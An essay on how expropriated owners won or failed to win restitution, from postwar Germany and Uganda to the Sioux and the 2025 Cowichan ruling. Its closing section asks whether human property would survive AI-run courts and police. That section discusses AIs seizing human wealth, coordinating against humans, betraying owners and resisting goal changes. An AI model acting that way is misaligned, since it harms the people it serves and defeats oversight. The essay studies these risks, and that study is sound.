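In November 1947 the American military government in Germany issued a law on property lost to Nazi persecution. It presumed that any sale by a Jewish owner after Hitler took power was made under duress. To keep a house, the buyer had to show at least that he had paid a fair price and that the seller had been free to use the money. Britain and France issued similar laws for their zones.

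A notarized deed no longer gave much protection to a buyer like Paul Rode, who had bought the Lavy family's villa cheaply and paid into a blocked account. Owners who recovered a building had to repay only the money they had been able to use. If a whole family had died, Jewish organizations could claim its property, which would otherwise have gone to the German state.

Many buyers resented the law and formed associations to fight it, but the occupying powers kept it in force. In 1952 West Germany went further and agreed to give Israel goods worth 3 billion marks and to pay 450 million marks to a body representing Jewish survivors elsewhere. Only 11 percent of West Germans fully approved in one survey, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer needed opposition votes to get the agreement through parliament. He had moral reasons for it, but he also wanted other Western countries to accept West Germany,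 which was then negotiating to have its foreign debts cut by about half. Germany has since paid Nazi victims more than €80 billion, mostly for imprisonment, ruined health and lost livelihoods rather than for property.

Armenian owners nearly got similar terms. In 1920 the defeated Ottoman government signed the Treaty of Sèvres, agreeing that the abandoned-property law was void and promising to restore what people had lost. Turkish nationalists rejected the treaty and won the war that followed, and the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne replaced Sèvres without the promise. Nobody could enforce Sèvres the way the Allies later enforced their restitution laws in occupied Germany.

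In 1982, three years after Idi Amin fell, a Ugandan law let the Asians he had expelled reclaim their property, but few returned while civil war continued. Yoweri Museveni, who took power in 1986, wanted foreign investment and aid, and the World Bank and donor governments pressed him to settle the claims. In the early 1990s officials returned thousands of properties, over the protests of Ugandans who had been living and trading in them. The two families that had owned the big sugar estates came back and rebuilt them. Many other owners sold what they recovered and stayed abroad.

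Museveni could hope that investors who had never been to Uganda would also notice the return of property and feel safer. The economy grew quickly in the 1990s, but peace, aid and high coffee prices helped too, so it is hard to say how much returning the property contributed.

### Payments to interned families

The American and Canadian governments, which won the Second World War, had removed people of Japanese descent from the Pacific coast during the war. Both governments were slow to pay them for the property they lost, and the payments were small.

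Under a 1948 law, Japanese Americans filed about 26,500 claims totaling $148 million. The government paid about $37 million, a quarter of what they claimed. Claimants had to document their losses, although many had lost their papers in the removal. The law did not cover lost income, and the government paid no interest.

In 1988 Congress apologized to Japanese Americans interned during World War II and gave $20,000 to each one who was still alive. About 82,000 people received the money, some $1.6 billion in all. The payments compensated for lost liberty, so a family that had lost a farm got the same amount per person as one that had owned nothing. Heirs of internees who had died before the law passed got nothing.

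Canada followed six weeks later with C$21,000 for each survivor. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse had estimated that Japanese Canadians lost C$443 million in property and income, in 1986 dollars. The payments, to about 18,000 people, totaled roughly C$380 million. The American law probably made it harder for Canada to keep refusing individual payments, since Canada had treated the owners' property worse than the United States had.

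By the 1980s Japanese Americans held two seats in the US Senate and two in the House from California. Both House members had lived in the camps as children. But Japanese Americans were still less than 1 percent of the population, so they needed other people's votes. They gained support after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court during the war.

### A century of interest on the Black Hills

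The Sioux began trying to sue the United States over the Black Hills soon after the First World War. They first needed an act of Congress, because the United States cannot be sued without its consent. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the history of the claim in its 1980 opinion.

| Year | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Congress | Let the Sioux sue |
| 1942 | Court of Claims | Dismissed the case, calling the claim a moral one |
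| 1946 | Congress | Created the Indian Claims Commission to hear old grievances |
| 1954 | Claims Commission | Ruled that the Sioux had not proved their case |
| 1958 | Claims Commission | Reopened it because their former lawyer had presented it badly |
| 1974 | Claims Commission | Found, by four votes to one, that the government had taken the land and owed compensation |
| 1975 | Court of Claims | Ruled that the 1942 decision barred any award of interest |
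| 1978 | Congress | Told the court to set the 1942 decision aside and decide again |
| 1979 | Court of Claims | Found an unconstitutional taking and awarded interest |
| 1980 | Supreme Court | Upheld the award |

By 1975 the government had stopped disputing that it had dealt dishonorably with the Sioux and owed them $17.5 million. After that, the two sides fought only over interest. The United States normally pays interest on old claims only if a statute requires it, but the Constitution's guarantee of just compensation also requires interest when the government has taken property.

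The government argued that Congress had taken nothing in 1877 because it had been managing the land on the tribe's behalf. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* the Supreme Court had presumed that Congress acted in good faith toward indigenous nations. This time it examined the record instead. Congress had promised rations in exchange for the hills, but nobody had tried to relate the value of the rations to the value of the land. Congress could still break a treaty after this ruling, but it might have to pay for what it took.

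The U.S. Court of Claims' *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979) sets the terms at 5 percent a year on $17,103,484, starting on February 28, 1877. Simple interest is calculated only on the original sum. Over the 103.3 years until the Supreme Court ruled, it gives

17.1 × (1 + 0.05 × 103.3) ≈ $105 million

Another $450,000, for gold that trespassing miners had removed, earned no interest. With compound interest, each year's interest earns interest in turn, and the result is

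17.1 × 1.05^103.3 ≈ $2.6 billion

The Sioux had little prospect of getting the larger figure, because the Supreme Court had refused the Cherokee compound interest on an older debt in 1926. But compound interest comes closer to what the delay was worth. If the United States had borrowed $17.1 million at 5 percent in 1877 to pay the Sioux, and kept borrowing to cover the interest, it would have owed about $2.6 billion by 1980. The simple interest it had to pay equals a compound rate of only about 1.8 percent a year. American consumer prices rose seven- or eightfold over the same century while the award grew sixfold, so the award would have bought less in 1980 than $17.1 million would have in 1877.

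### Why the Sioux refused the money

The Sioux had wanted the hills back. The Lakota regard them as sacred, and tribal leaders have argued that accepting the award would amount to agreeing to a sale their ancestors rejected. The money has stayed in government accounts, earning interest. According to Jace Weaver's introduction to *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, it now exceeds $2 billion, and the Sioux, who are among the poorest people in the country, still refuse it. Divided equally among 150,000 people, $2 billion would be about $13,000 each.

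Refusing the money does not legally restore the title, but it may keep a political claim alive, as it had for the Taos Pueblo of New Mexico. The Pueblo turned down money for Blue Lake, a sacred site the government had put in a national forest, and in 1970 Congress returned the lake with 48,000 acres around it. A 1985 bill would have given the Sioux about 1.3 million acres of federal land in the Black Hills and left private land alone, but Congress never passed it.

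### Settlements for a fraction of the loss

The Indian Claims Commission could award money but not return land. By the time it closed in 1978, it had awarded tribes about $818 million, or less than $600 for each Native American counted in the 1980 census. It generally valued land as of the date it was taken and added no interest, and it could deduct some of what the government had since spent on the tribe.

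The *Cobell* lawsuit concerned allotted land. The government had collected rent and royalties for individual owners for a century and could not show how much it owed them. Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, sued in 1996. The plaintiffs asked for more than $40 billion, and in 2008 a judge awarded $455 million. The next year the two sides settled for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion went to the account holders, and $1.9 billion was for buying small shares in divided parcels from willing sellers and transferring those shares to tribes.

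New Zealand has settled Māori claims tribe by tribe since the 1990s, with apologies, money and some public land. In 1995 Waikato-Tainui, a group of tribes whose land the Crown had confiscated in the 1860s, accepted a package worth NZ$170 million. That is about 1.4 percent of their loss, which is commonly estimated at NZ$12 billion. Estimates of the share recovered in other large settlements are mostly similar, although they depend heavily on how one values land taken more than a century ago.

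In the 1980s the New Zealand government wanted to transfer public land to new state companies. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1987 that it could not do so without protecting Māori claims, which gave the government a reason to negotiate. But after a tribunal recommended in 1992 that the government acquire some privately owned farms for a Māori community, Parliament barred the tribunal from recommending the acquisition of private land again.

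### Recognizing the title itself

In *Mabo v. Queensland* (1992), Australia's High Court ruled that the Meriam people still owned their islands in the Torres Strait, 113 years after Queensland annexed them. Eddie Mabo, who brought the case, had died a few months before the ruling. Courts had long treated Australia as land without owners. The ruling applied across the country, but native title survived only where governments had not already granted the land to someone else, so suburban homeowners kept their land. Most of the land where indigenous Australians have since won recognition is remote.

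Canada's Supreme Court first declared Aboriginal title in 2014, as JFK Law's *BC Court of Appeal Confirms Aboriginal Title to Entire Claim Area* (2026) notes. Aboriginal title is an indigenous nation's collective right to land it occupied when the Crown claimed sovereignty. The court recognized the Tsilhqot'in nation's title to more than 1,700 square kilometers of central British Columbia, but the nation had not asked for any private land.

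In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), a criminal appeal, the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation, which includes much of Tulsa. Allotment had broken up the Creeks' land but had not ended the reservation. Oklahoma therefore could not prosecute Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, for crimes committed there. The ruling restored tribal and federal authority over many crimes but did not transfer title to any land. Oklahoma courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee and other reservations. In 2022, after one justice in the majority had died, the Court gave the state back part of its power to prosecute.

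### Had the price fallen?

The law may have eventually restrained governments in these cases, or governments may have given way once they had little to lose by honoring the owners' claims. In support of the first reading, the US government fought the Sioux claim for almost sixty years and lost in its own courts. The Australian and New Zealand rulings also forced governments to change course.

The Black Hills figures support the second reading. Federal spending in 1877 was about $241 million, so paying the fair price then would have taken 7 percent of a year's budget. In 1980 the government spent about $590 billion, and the whole award, including interest, equaled roughly an hour and a half of that spending. Miners had long since taken most of the gold they could easily reach, and no landowner in South Dakota had to move.

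| Owners | Approximate wait | What they received | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in western Germany | 10 years | Buildings, firms and money | Germany lost the war |
| Ugandan Asians | 20 years | Buildings and businesses | Amin fell, and a new government wanted capital |
| Japanese Americans | 46 years | $20,000 for each survivor | Seats in Congress, new evidence and wider sympathy |
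| Sioux | 103 years | $106 million, never accepted | Congress waived its defenses, and judges found a taking |
| Waikato-Tainui | 130 years | NZ$170 million in money and public land | A court gave Māori claims some leverage |

Germany and Uganda were the only countries where many private holders had to give up the property, and in both, the government that had protected them had fallen. Governments that never fell paid with taxes or public land, which spread the cost across so many people that few voters had reason to object.

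Judges still affected the outcome, within limits that lawmakers set. Congress had to let the Sioux into court three times, but its 1978 law left the decision to the judges, and a sponsor assured the House that the law did not guarantee the Sioux any interest. The judges multiplied the award by six. Low cost probably explains why Congress allowed the case better than it explains how much the Sioux won.

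### *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*

Judges' power is better tested when recognizing an old title would be expensive. On August 7, 2025, British Columbia's Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled that the Cowichan have Aboriginal title to about 300 hectares in Richmond, a city next to Vancouver. Canada's federal opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, said in *Putting private property first* that the land was worth more than a billion dollars.

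The trial took 513 days, and Paul Seaman, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, thinks it was probably the longest in Canadian history. The Cowichan had claimed about 1,846 acres (750 hectares) around an old village site on the Fraser River. OKT Law's *The historic Cowichan decision* lists the current owners as the federal government, the city, the port authority, and private parties who did not take part in the case. According to Osler's *Aboriginal title and private property*, no Canadian court had before recognized Aboriginal title over an area that included privately owned land.

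The judge, Barbara Young, found that the Crown had unjustifiably infringed the Cowichan's title by granting the land to others. She declared most of the federal government's and the city's own titles there invalid, but suspended that part of the ruling for 18 months to let the parties make arrangements. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel private titles, and she left those in place and told the province to negotiate over them.

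That did not reassure the private owners. Montrose Properties, the largest of them, asked the court to reopen the case because it had had no chance to defend its land. *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (Powless, 2026) reported that a judge refused in June. The Musqueam, another First Nation, are appealing alongside the province and the city (Daily Hive, *City of Richmond and Musqueam First Nation to appeal Cowichan land ruling*). The Musqueam say the land is part of their own traditional territory, and their chief promised that they would not be "coming for anyone's private property" if they won (The Canadian Press, 2025).

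Other courts have since weakened the Cowichan's position. In December 2025 New Brunswick's appeal court held that judges cannot declare Aboriginal title over private land, and in May 2026 Canada's Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said this gave the province a "clear path" in its own appeal, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Ruling against Aboriginal title on private land is allowed to stand* (2026). The New Brunswick ruling does not bind courts in British Columbia, and the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case does not mean it agrees with the result. As of early December 2026 the Cowichan appeals were still pending. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the Nuchatlaht First Nation's claim to about 200 square kilometers of Nootka Island, according to The Canadian Press' *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal* (2026).

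The provincial election of October 24, 2026 took place before the appeal judges ruled. Ahead of the vote, a new group called the Property Rights Defence Fund asked candidates to support a law under which private ownership would extinguish Aboriginal title. *'An eternity of agony'* (Forster, 2026) quotes the law professor Douglas Harris, who said it was "just wrong" to think that proclaiming property rights would make Aboriginal title go away. The Conservatives won about 64 of the 93 seats, according to *Lorne Doerkson leads B.C. Conservatives to power with thumping two-thirds majority* (The Canadian Press, 2026). They had campaigned on the economy as well as property, so the result was not simply a vote on the Cowichan ruling.

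On November 24 the new premier, Lorne Doerkson, published instructions to his ministers. *BC cabinet ministers given lengthy to-do lists for next four years* (Jäger, 2026) reports that the instructions call for a Property Rights Defence Act to uphold private titles and another act to publicize land claims before any agreement becomes binding. Ministers are also to repeal the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act, which the legislature passed in 2019 with every party's support. That act requires the province to bring its laws into line with a United Nations declaration. The First Nations Summit (2026), which represents First Nations in the province, asked Doerkson to work with them rather than act alone.

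*B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case* (Powless, 2026) reports that the government has already asked the Supreme Court to delay a separate case about mining claims because it expects the repeal to make the issues moot. The government cannot dispose of the Cowichan title as easily, because Canada's constitution has protected existing Aboriginal rights since 1982 and a province has no power to extinguish Aboriginal title by passing a law.

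## Humans relying on enforcement run by AI

Human judges will decide the Cowichan appeals, and human officials will enforce the rulings. In many forecasts of life after machines take over paid work, AI systems also do most of the work of courts, police and armies. People could then still own land and shares, but they would keep them only if the AI systems, or whoever directs those systems, honored their titles.

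### Why ownership would matter

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave a reason to think that ownership could secure humans a lasting share of the future. Suppose 99 groups of people with aligned AIs each control 1 percent of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI controls the remaining 1 percent. Under what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, each group can have its own AI find and follow any plan the unaligned AI finds for gaining wealth or influence. All hundred parties should then do equally well on average, so people can expect to keep 99 percent.

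The groups need to acquire flexible influence, meaning money, computing power and other resources that help with almost any goal, but they don't need to know yet what they want from the future. They also need aligned AIs, because otherwise they could not match the unaligned AI's planning. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

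The 99 percent has to consist of resources that people can use. If people hold title to 99 of the world's 100 data centers, but the guards and machines at 66 of those obey someone else, they start with 33 percent. Seizure is also hard to copy, because if only one party commands the police, the others cannot send the police to take data centers. So the assumption works only if someone enforces titles, or if people's own AIs can defend their property.

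### Who would control the enforcers

AI police and soldiers might obey a few people, such as a president or the heads of an AI company, and leave everyone else powerless. Or the AIs might act on their own aims, and then even the richest humans would be powerless.

In the past, rulers who robbed a group needed many helpers, such as Idi Amin's soldiers or the Berlin officials who handled confiscated Jewish property. Helpers can refuse, steal or change sides. A small group that commanded AI police would need almost no human helpers, so it could rob nearly everyone else. But if it already controlled the AI economy, it might have little use for other people's houses and savings. Mowshowitz expects that most such groups would share some of their wealth while keeping control. He says that people with no capital and no leverage would in effect be living on charity, even if it came as a government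 payment. Their position would be close to that of Hume's powerless creatures.

Writers on human property after AI mostly have the other situation in mind, in which the AIs have aims of their own.

### Retirees, pensioners and trading partners

In a 2009 essay that Assadi cites, the economist Robin Hanson asked people to imagine choosing a country to retire in. They would care much more about low prices and safety from theft than about how the locals answered surveys about their values. Hanson concluded that humans should want capable robots that obey a law acceptable to both sides, whatever else the robots value. He thought that if robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, human savings would buy a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world.

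A retiree can compare many countries' records and leave if the laws change, but humans under AI enforcement would have nowhere else to go. Hanson's condition that robots use the same law for everyone is also the hardest part to secure. Georgia, for example, enforced contracts among its own citizens while it gave away Cherokee land by lottery.

Dwarkesh Patel compares humans to pensioners. Americans with six-figure incomes give up roughly a fifth of their pay to support old people they have never met, because becoming outlaws or emigrating would be worse. Patel thinks AIs might support humans for the same reason, as long as the burden stayed moderate. He also points out that humans enter this period owning the computers, factories and power plants. An AI company could build its own civilization in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing car factories from humans, so AIs that built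 separately would fall behind those that traded.

But American pensioners can vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old. Neither condition is guaranteed to have an equivalent between humans and AIs. The advantage of leasing from humans would also shrink as AIs built or bought factories of their own.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that trade is the main safeguard. They want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their model, humans and AIs can each attack or hold back. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither attacks, they get only 6,000 between them without trade, so both sides attack. Enforceable contracts allow a series of small exchanges, each worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side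 has more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But with a discount factor of d per exchange, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3/(1 − d), which is less than 5,000 if d is below 0.9994. That threshold equals a discount factor of about 0.80 a year if the two sides trade once a day, or about 0.97 if they trade once a week. Trade can therefore prevent an attack only if the parties trade often or are very patient.

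Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might hire humans even if it were better at every job. They imagine an AI that only wants to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips. Any computing time it spends steering repair robots is time not spent finding primes, so it does better to pay humans to maintain the servers. Humans can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. If the AI were short of energy instead, supporting human workers would use up what it lacked, and it would gain by seizing the power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that their safeguard fails if human labor loses all value to AIs.

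They also note that foreign companies and immigrants in the United States own property although they cannot vote, and that few governments tax such owners so heavily that their property rights become worthless. A government that did so would lose the benefits of dealing with them, so this protection also depends on the owners being useful to the government.

### Owners who expect to become obsolete

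Assadi assumes that humans will eventually do no useful work and live entirely off their property. He too wants AIs to have property rights, but his argument does not depend on AIs needing human labor.

In the AXRP interview he imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in increasing order of capability. If the AIs take the property of idle humans, the A models will see that an owner who stops being useful can lose everything. They still have work, but better models will one day replace them and make them idle owners too, so they have a reason to defend idle humans now. The B models have the same reason, though they will be replaced later.

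Filan objected that the AIs could draw a line between those who do some useful work and those who do none. Assadi replied that the A models would eventually do no useful work either, and would still have savings to protect. This reply makes the obsolescence argument stronger than the comparison with pensioners, because it explains why AIs might expect to need the same protection themselves.

The argument breaks down if some generation of AIs knows that nothing will replace it. That generation could rob idle owners without fear. The generation before it would expect to be robbed however well it behaved, so it would have no reason to hold back either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first AIs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result also requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. When Filan suggested that AI progress might reach a limit, Assadi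 answered that the economy could keep changing as fashions do, so no AI could be sure of staying useful. He called this answer speculative.

AIs in no danger of becoming obsolete might still leave humans' property alone to avoid a general strike, because weaker AIs that feared for their own property might refuse to work for the same wages. Filan suggested that if the top models made up 60 percent of the workforce, they could get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. He also expected small models to remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, so the top models would have to build new small ones.

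How much fear it would take to protect humans depends on how much they own. Let s be the humans' share of all wealth, and let p be the added chance that an AI owner later loses everything because the seizure set a precedent. If AI owners divide the humans' property in proportion to what they already have, a fortune of 1 grows to 1/(1 − s). On average they gain as long as

(1 − p)/(1 − s) > 1

which is true whenever p is smaller than s.

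| Humans' share of all wealth | What a fortune of 1 becomes | Added risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 90% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 10% |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1% |

Humans would own nearly everything at first, so AIs' fear of setting a precedent for seizing property could hardly protect them. Humans would have to rely on still being useful and controlling the police. Once AIs owned most of the wealth, even a slight fear of that precedent could be enough to protect humans' property. The danger would be greatest in between, if humans had lost their usefulness and their control of the police but still owned most of the world.

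### Doubts that titles would survive

Mowshowitz quotes several people who think it strange to expect people's property titles to last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a legal claim against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says property has not historically survived changes this large.

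Habryka's claim is too broad. British owners kept land in Virginia through the American Revolution and the War of 1812, and most governments that defaulted on foreign bonds eventually paid something. But the governments in both cases wanted more trade or more loans, and the doubters describe a world in which AIs want nothing more from humans.

Mowshowitz adds that AIs with property rights would soon own most of the capital, because they would be the best investors. If humans were losing their wealth too slowly, he expects AIs to band together and take it while continuing to respect one another's property. Assadi responds to this kind of worry by arguing that even perfectly rational parties struggle to cooperate when they cannot verify each other's strength or bind themselves to future promises, and that AIs would share these problems to some degree. This is a good reason to doubt that all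 AIs would act as one, but a weaker reason to expect humans to be safe, since the Germans who bought Jewish houses did not need perfect coordination.

Beren Millidge thinks humans could lose their position even if no one seizes their property. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics in nearly every society. Industry needed huge investments, so they seemed well placed to dominate it too. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without violence.

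Most of the growth came from factories and railways that newcomers built, often by reinvesting their own profits. Landowners could not easily buy a share of every new business, and they understood farming far better than manufacturing. Those who invested depended on managers who knew much more than they did. Millidge expects human investors to have the same trouble with companies run by AIs.

He also points out that small losses compound. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they are down to half after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, which he thinks is closer to today's economy, they have less than 1 percent after seven. They may still get richer, because an owner whose share falls from 100 percent to 1 percent while the economy grows a thousandfold ends up with ten times as much.

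A commenter on Patel's essay also mentioned the European aristocracy, and doubted that any group had kept political power after losing all its economic power. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher whose reply Mowshowitz summarizes, expects humans' capacity for violence to fall toward zero along with their share of capital. He expects that they will then be unable to back up a threat and will lose control of the state.

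Some aristocrats kept their land after losing power, and some British dukes are still very rich. But in Japan after 1945, the government forced landlords to sell most of their rented farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. The tenants already farmed the land and could carry on without the landlords. Property rights might also erode gradually, as the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*.

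As their share of wealth shrank, humans would become weaker, but other owners would also have less reason to rob them. Those owners would give up very little by respecting the property of people who own 0.1 percent of everything, unless that 0.1 percent included something they badly wanted, such as Earth's land and energy.

### How much conquerors took

Assadi told Filan that technologically advanced societies rarely took everything from the weaker ones they conquered, although people who worry about AI often point to such conquests. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land, and the princes of Hyderabad kept theirs until 1948, after British rule in India had ended. He also said the Mongols considered killing the people of conquered China and turning the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

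Assadi is right that conquerors usually took only part of the property, but in several of his examples they spared owners who were useful to them. He explains that the Spanish made Aztec royals into nobles because this made the country easier to govern. The Mongols needed Chinese farmers to pay taxes. An AI that could govern without human nobles and grow food without human farmers would have neither of these reasons to spare human owners.

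The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. He contrasted Andrew Jackson's removal policy, which he considered irrational, with Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan. Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest. Assadi described this as a partly forced sale that would have left them as small self-governing nations inside the United States. When Filan pressed him, he agreed that the plan was expropriation to some degree. He called it economically rational but did not say it was just.

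That is a large concession, because although keeping a tenth of their land is much better for the owners than removal, most people would not call their property safe if they expected to lose nine-tenths of it. A bargaining example from Salib and Goldstein supports the same concern. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each would expect to end up with 40 percent, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. If the AIs instead had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 percent, humans could expect 4.9 percent from fighting and the AIs 93.1 percent, so a peaceful settlement would leave humans with between 4.9 and 6.9 percent.

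Filan also worried that once one AI had expropriated someone, others would have less reason to hold back. He supposed that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating someone. If the chances are independent, a hundred AIs have a 39 percent chance of producing at least one expropriation, and five hundred have a 92 percent chance. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed settlers on Cherokee land. Filan answered that the country could hardly have policed its own president.

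Assadi accepts that taking everything in Tasmania was probably in the Europeans' interest, but he gives two reasons to expect a better result for humans. The gap between the Europeans and the Tasmanians was enormous, and they had never shared a system of property. Filan points out that the gap between AIs and humans might one day be just as wide. Assadi answers that by then the two would have shared a property system for a long time.

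That answer has little historical support. German Jews, Ugandan Asians and Japanese Canadians held their houses and shops under the same property law as the people who took them. The takers therefore had to single out these owners by a rule or an order, and they did so within a few years.

Assadi expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose what they own. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. His main remaining worry is that a single AI, or a closely coordinated society of them, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer needs anyone else.

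### The six costs under AI-run enforcement

Under AI-run enforcement, most of the six costs in the accounting rule for seizures would depend on who controlled the enforcers.

| Cost of seizure | If AIs obey a few people | If AIs act on their own aims | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force (F) | Very low | Low, unless owners have capable AIs too | Tax sales of allotted land |
| Lost dealings (D) | Low once the group needs no outside capital | High at first, then falling | Philip II and the Genoese |
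| Sanctions (S) | Depends on foreign governments | Depends on rival AIs | The blockade of Venezuela |
| Lost services (R) | Low once AIs do the work | Low once AIs do the work | Jewish lenders in England |
| Insecurity (I) | Low, except within the ruling group | Depends on how the AIs define the victims | German industry and the kulaks |
| Resistance (M) | Depends on whether AIs refuse orders | Depends on the AIs' values | *Worcester v. Georgia* |

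F would probably fall furthest. In the First World War a custodian could take over a factory with a few letters, but someone still had to write them and a bank clerk had to comply. AI systems that ran the banks and land registries could reassign millions of titles in an afternoon. The human owners might still be able to do damage. Assadi notes that weak groups have often inflicted heavy losses on conquerors through insurgency, and Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy valuable resources if AIs took over. Filan's reply about computers applies to both ideas, because the machines' owners will spend more on guarding them as they become more valuable.

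Dealing with humans would matter most to AIs in the early years. Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs with no use for human labor may still want to buy resources from humans, but only until they have what they want. Native nations had lost most of their leverage in a similar way by the 1870s. The Genoese bankers did better because they refused Philip II as a group. Billions of human owners would find it much harder to act together, so an AI could deal with the willing ones and ignore the rest.

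A foreign government with its own AI forces might protect its citizens' property abroad, as Britain sometimes did with warships. It could also trade the owners' claims away, as France did with the tsarist bonds. If the AIs had their own aims, outside protection would have to come mainly from other AIs. That protection would be weak if police forces everywhere ran on copies of the same model, since there might be no outsider to object.

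German firms were hurt by losing the skills of the Jewish managers they dismissed. Humans who only held shares would be more like the Jewish owners, because factories would run just as well without them. A government could tax human wealth for a while, but it might prefer to take people's savings all at once, much as Henry III did with his Jewish lenders.

If AIs took some owners' property, whether other owners felt insecure would depend on how the AIs defined their targets. A rule against idle owners would alarm any AI that expected to become obsolete, much as the campaign against "kulaks" alarmed other peasants. A rule against humans would alarm AIs much less, since no AI could become human. Similarly, non-Jewish industrialists in Nazi Germany had little reason to fear rules that applied only to Jews. The clear line between humans and AIs therefore weakens the argument that AIs would protect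 human property for fear of losing their own once they became obsolete.

Financial ties could spread the losses from a seizure to owners who were not its target. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Portugal, where foreign merchants lost the money they had lent whenever the Inquisition imprisoned their debtors, and became reluctant to trade there. If AIs lent to humans and held shares in the same companies as humans, seizing human property would also cost many AI owners money.

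If a few people gave the orders, the insecurity that restrained them would be mainly fear of one another. A member of the group who helped rob outsiders might wonder who would be left to defend him later, as England's Tories had reason to wonder under James II.

### Advantages that earlier owners lacked

In past expropriations, including that of the Cherokee, the people who objected seldom commanded the people with guns. Developers could train AI police to refuse to carry out unlawful seizures. Legal and moral resistance could then restrain a taker more than it ever has.

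Developers cannot yet rely on training to stop AI enforcers from taking people's property. Salib and Goldstein write that no one knows how to make sure AI systems pursue the goals people want, and they cite experiments in which AIs resisted attempts to change their goals. Assadi is more hopeful about the first generations of AI, but expects values to drift as people and AIs keep copying the models that succeed. Protecting people from the AIs themselves also calls for different training than protecting them from the AIs' controllers. An AI that always obeys its controllers would not rob people for its own purposes, but it would rob them if its controllers ordered it to. An AI that refuses bad orders protects people from its controllers, as long as its own judgment is good.

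Even a perfectly law-abiding AI would carry out a lawful expropriation. It would have sold Kiowa farms for unpaid taxes and listed ten owners for a Māori block, because the law required officials to do so. AIs with the vote, or a few people who wrote the laws, could set a land tax that idle owners could not pay. Salib and Goldstein's framework makes no strong prediction about whether AIs should have political rights. Human owners may have more reason to worry about whether their own votes would still count. Mowshowitz doubts that an electorate with no economic or military strength would still have real power.

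Humans would also start out owning the property and having written the law. Owning property first did little by itself to protect Native nations and Māori, because settlers brought their own courts and could declare that indigenous people held a lesser kind of title. AIs, by contrast, would at first hold their wages and shares through registers and courts that humans had set up. Anyone who wanted to take human property would have to invent a lesser title for humans without casting doubt on everyone else's. This is possible, as the Nazis showed with their property decrees, but it takes deliberate effort.

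The newest advantage would be capable AI agents working for ordinary owners. Three Coeur d'Alene men needed a lawyer and several years to defeat their forced patents, and most people in their position had no lawyer. An agent could watch every proposed law, challenge a bad valuation the same day, move savings abroad before a border closed, and find thousands of other owners with the same complaint. Christiano argues that agents like these let people match the plans of an unaligned AI.

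However, agents can betray the people they serve, as some guardians of Creek Freedmen's children did in Oklahoma. A human who could not follow an AI agent's reasoning would be nearly as dependent as those children were. If the stronger party controlled the computers the agent ran on, it could also switch the agent off or retrain it before seizing the human's property.
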